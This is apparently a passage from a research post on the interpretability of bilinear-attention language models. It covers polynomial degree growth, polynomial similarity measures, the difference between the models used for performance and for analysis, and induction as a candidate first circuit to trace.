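Two layers of bilinear attention form a polynomial of degree 25. With 256 channels, it has 257²⁵, or about 10⁶⁰, coefficients for each output. A model with 12 blocks, each with bilinear attention and a bilinear MLP, could reach degree 10¹². Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues can measure how similar two such polynomials are by working through the layers one at a time, without writing out the coefficients. But understanding the model requires a short description of what the polynomial does, which a similarity score does not provide.

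Riggs acknowledges that splitting these models into terms of different degree would fail because the number of terms grows exponentially. The post's author has struggled to find a decomposition with a clear meaning, and comments that existing decompositions reduce the number of parts in each layer but leave the parts densely connected between layers.

The evidence on performance also comes from different models than the evidence on analysis. Riggs's 500-million-parameter models normalize their queries and keys, as in QK-norm, so they are not fully polynomial. The language model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues analyzed lacks this normalization but is more than 150 times smaller. Nobody appears to have traced a circuit from the weights of a bilinear-attention language model. Induction would be a natural first test, since two attention layers are enough for it and researchers already know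 what to look for.
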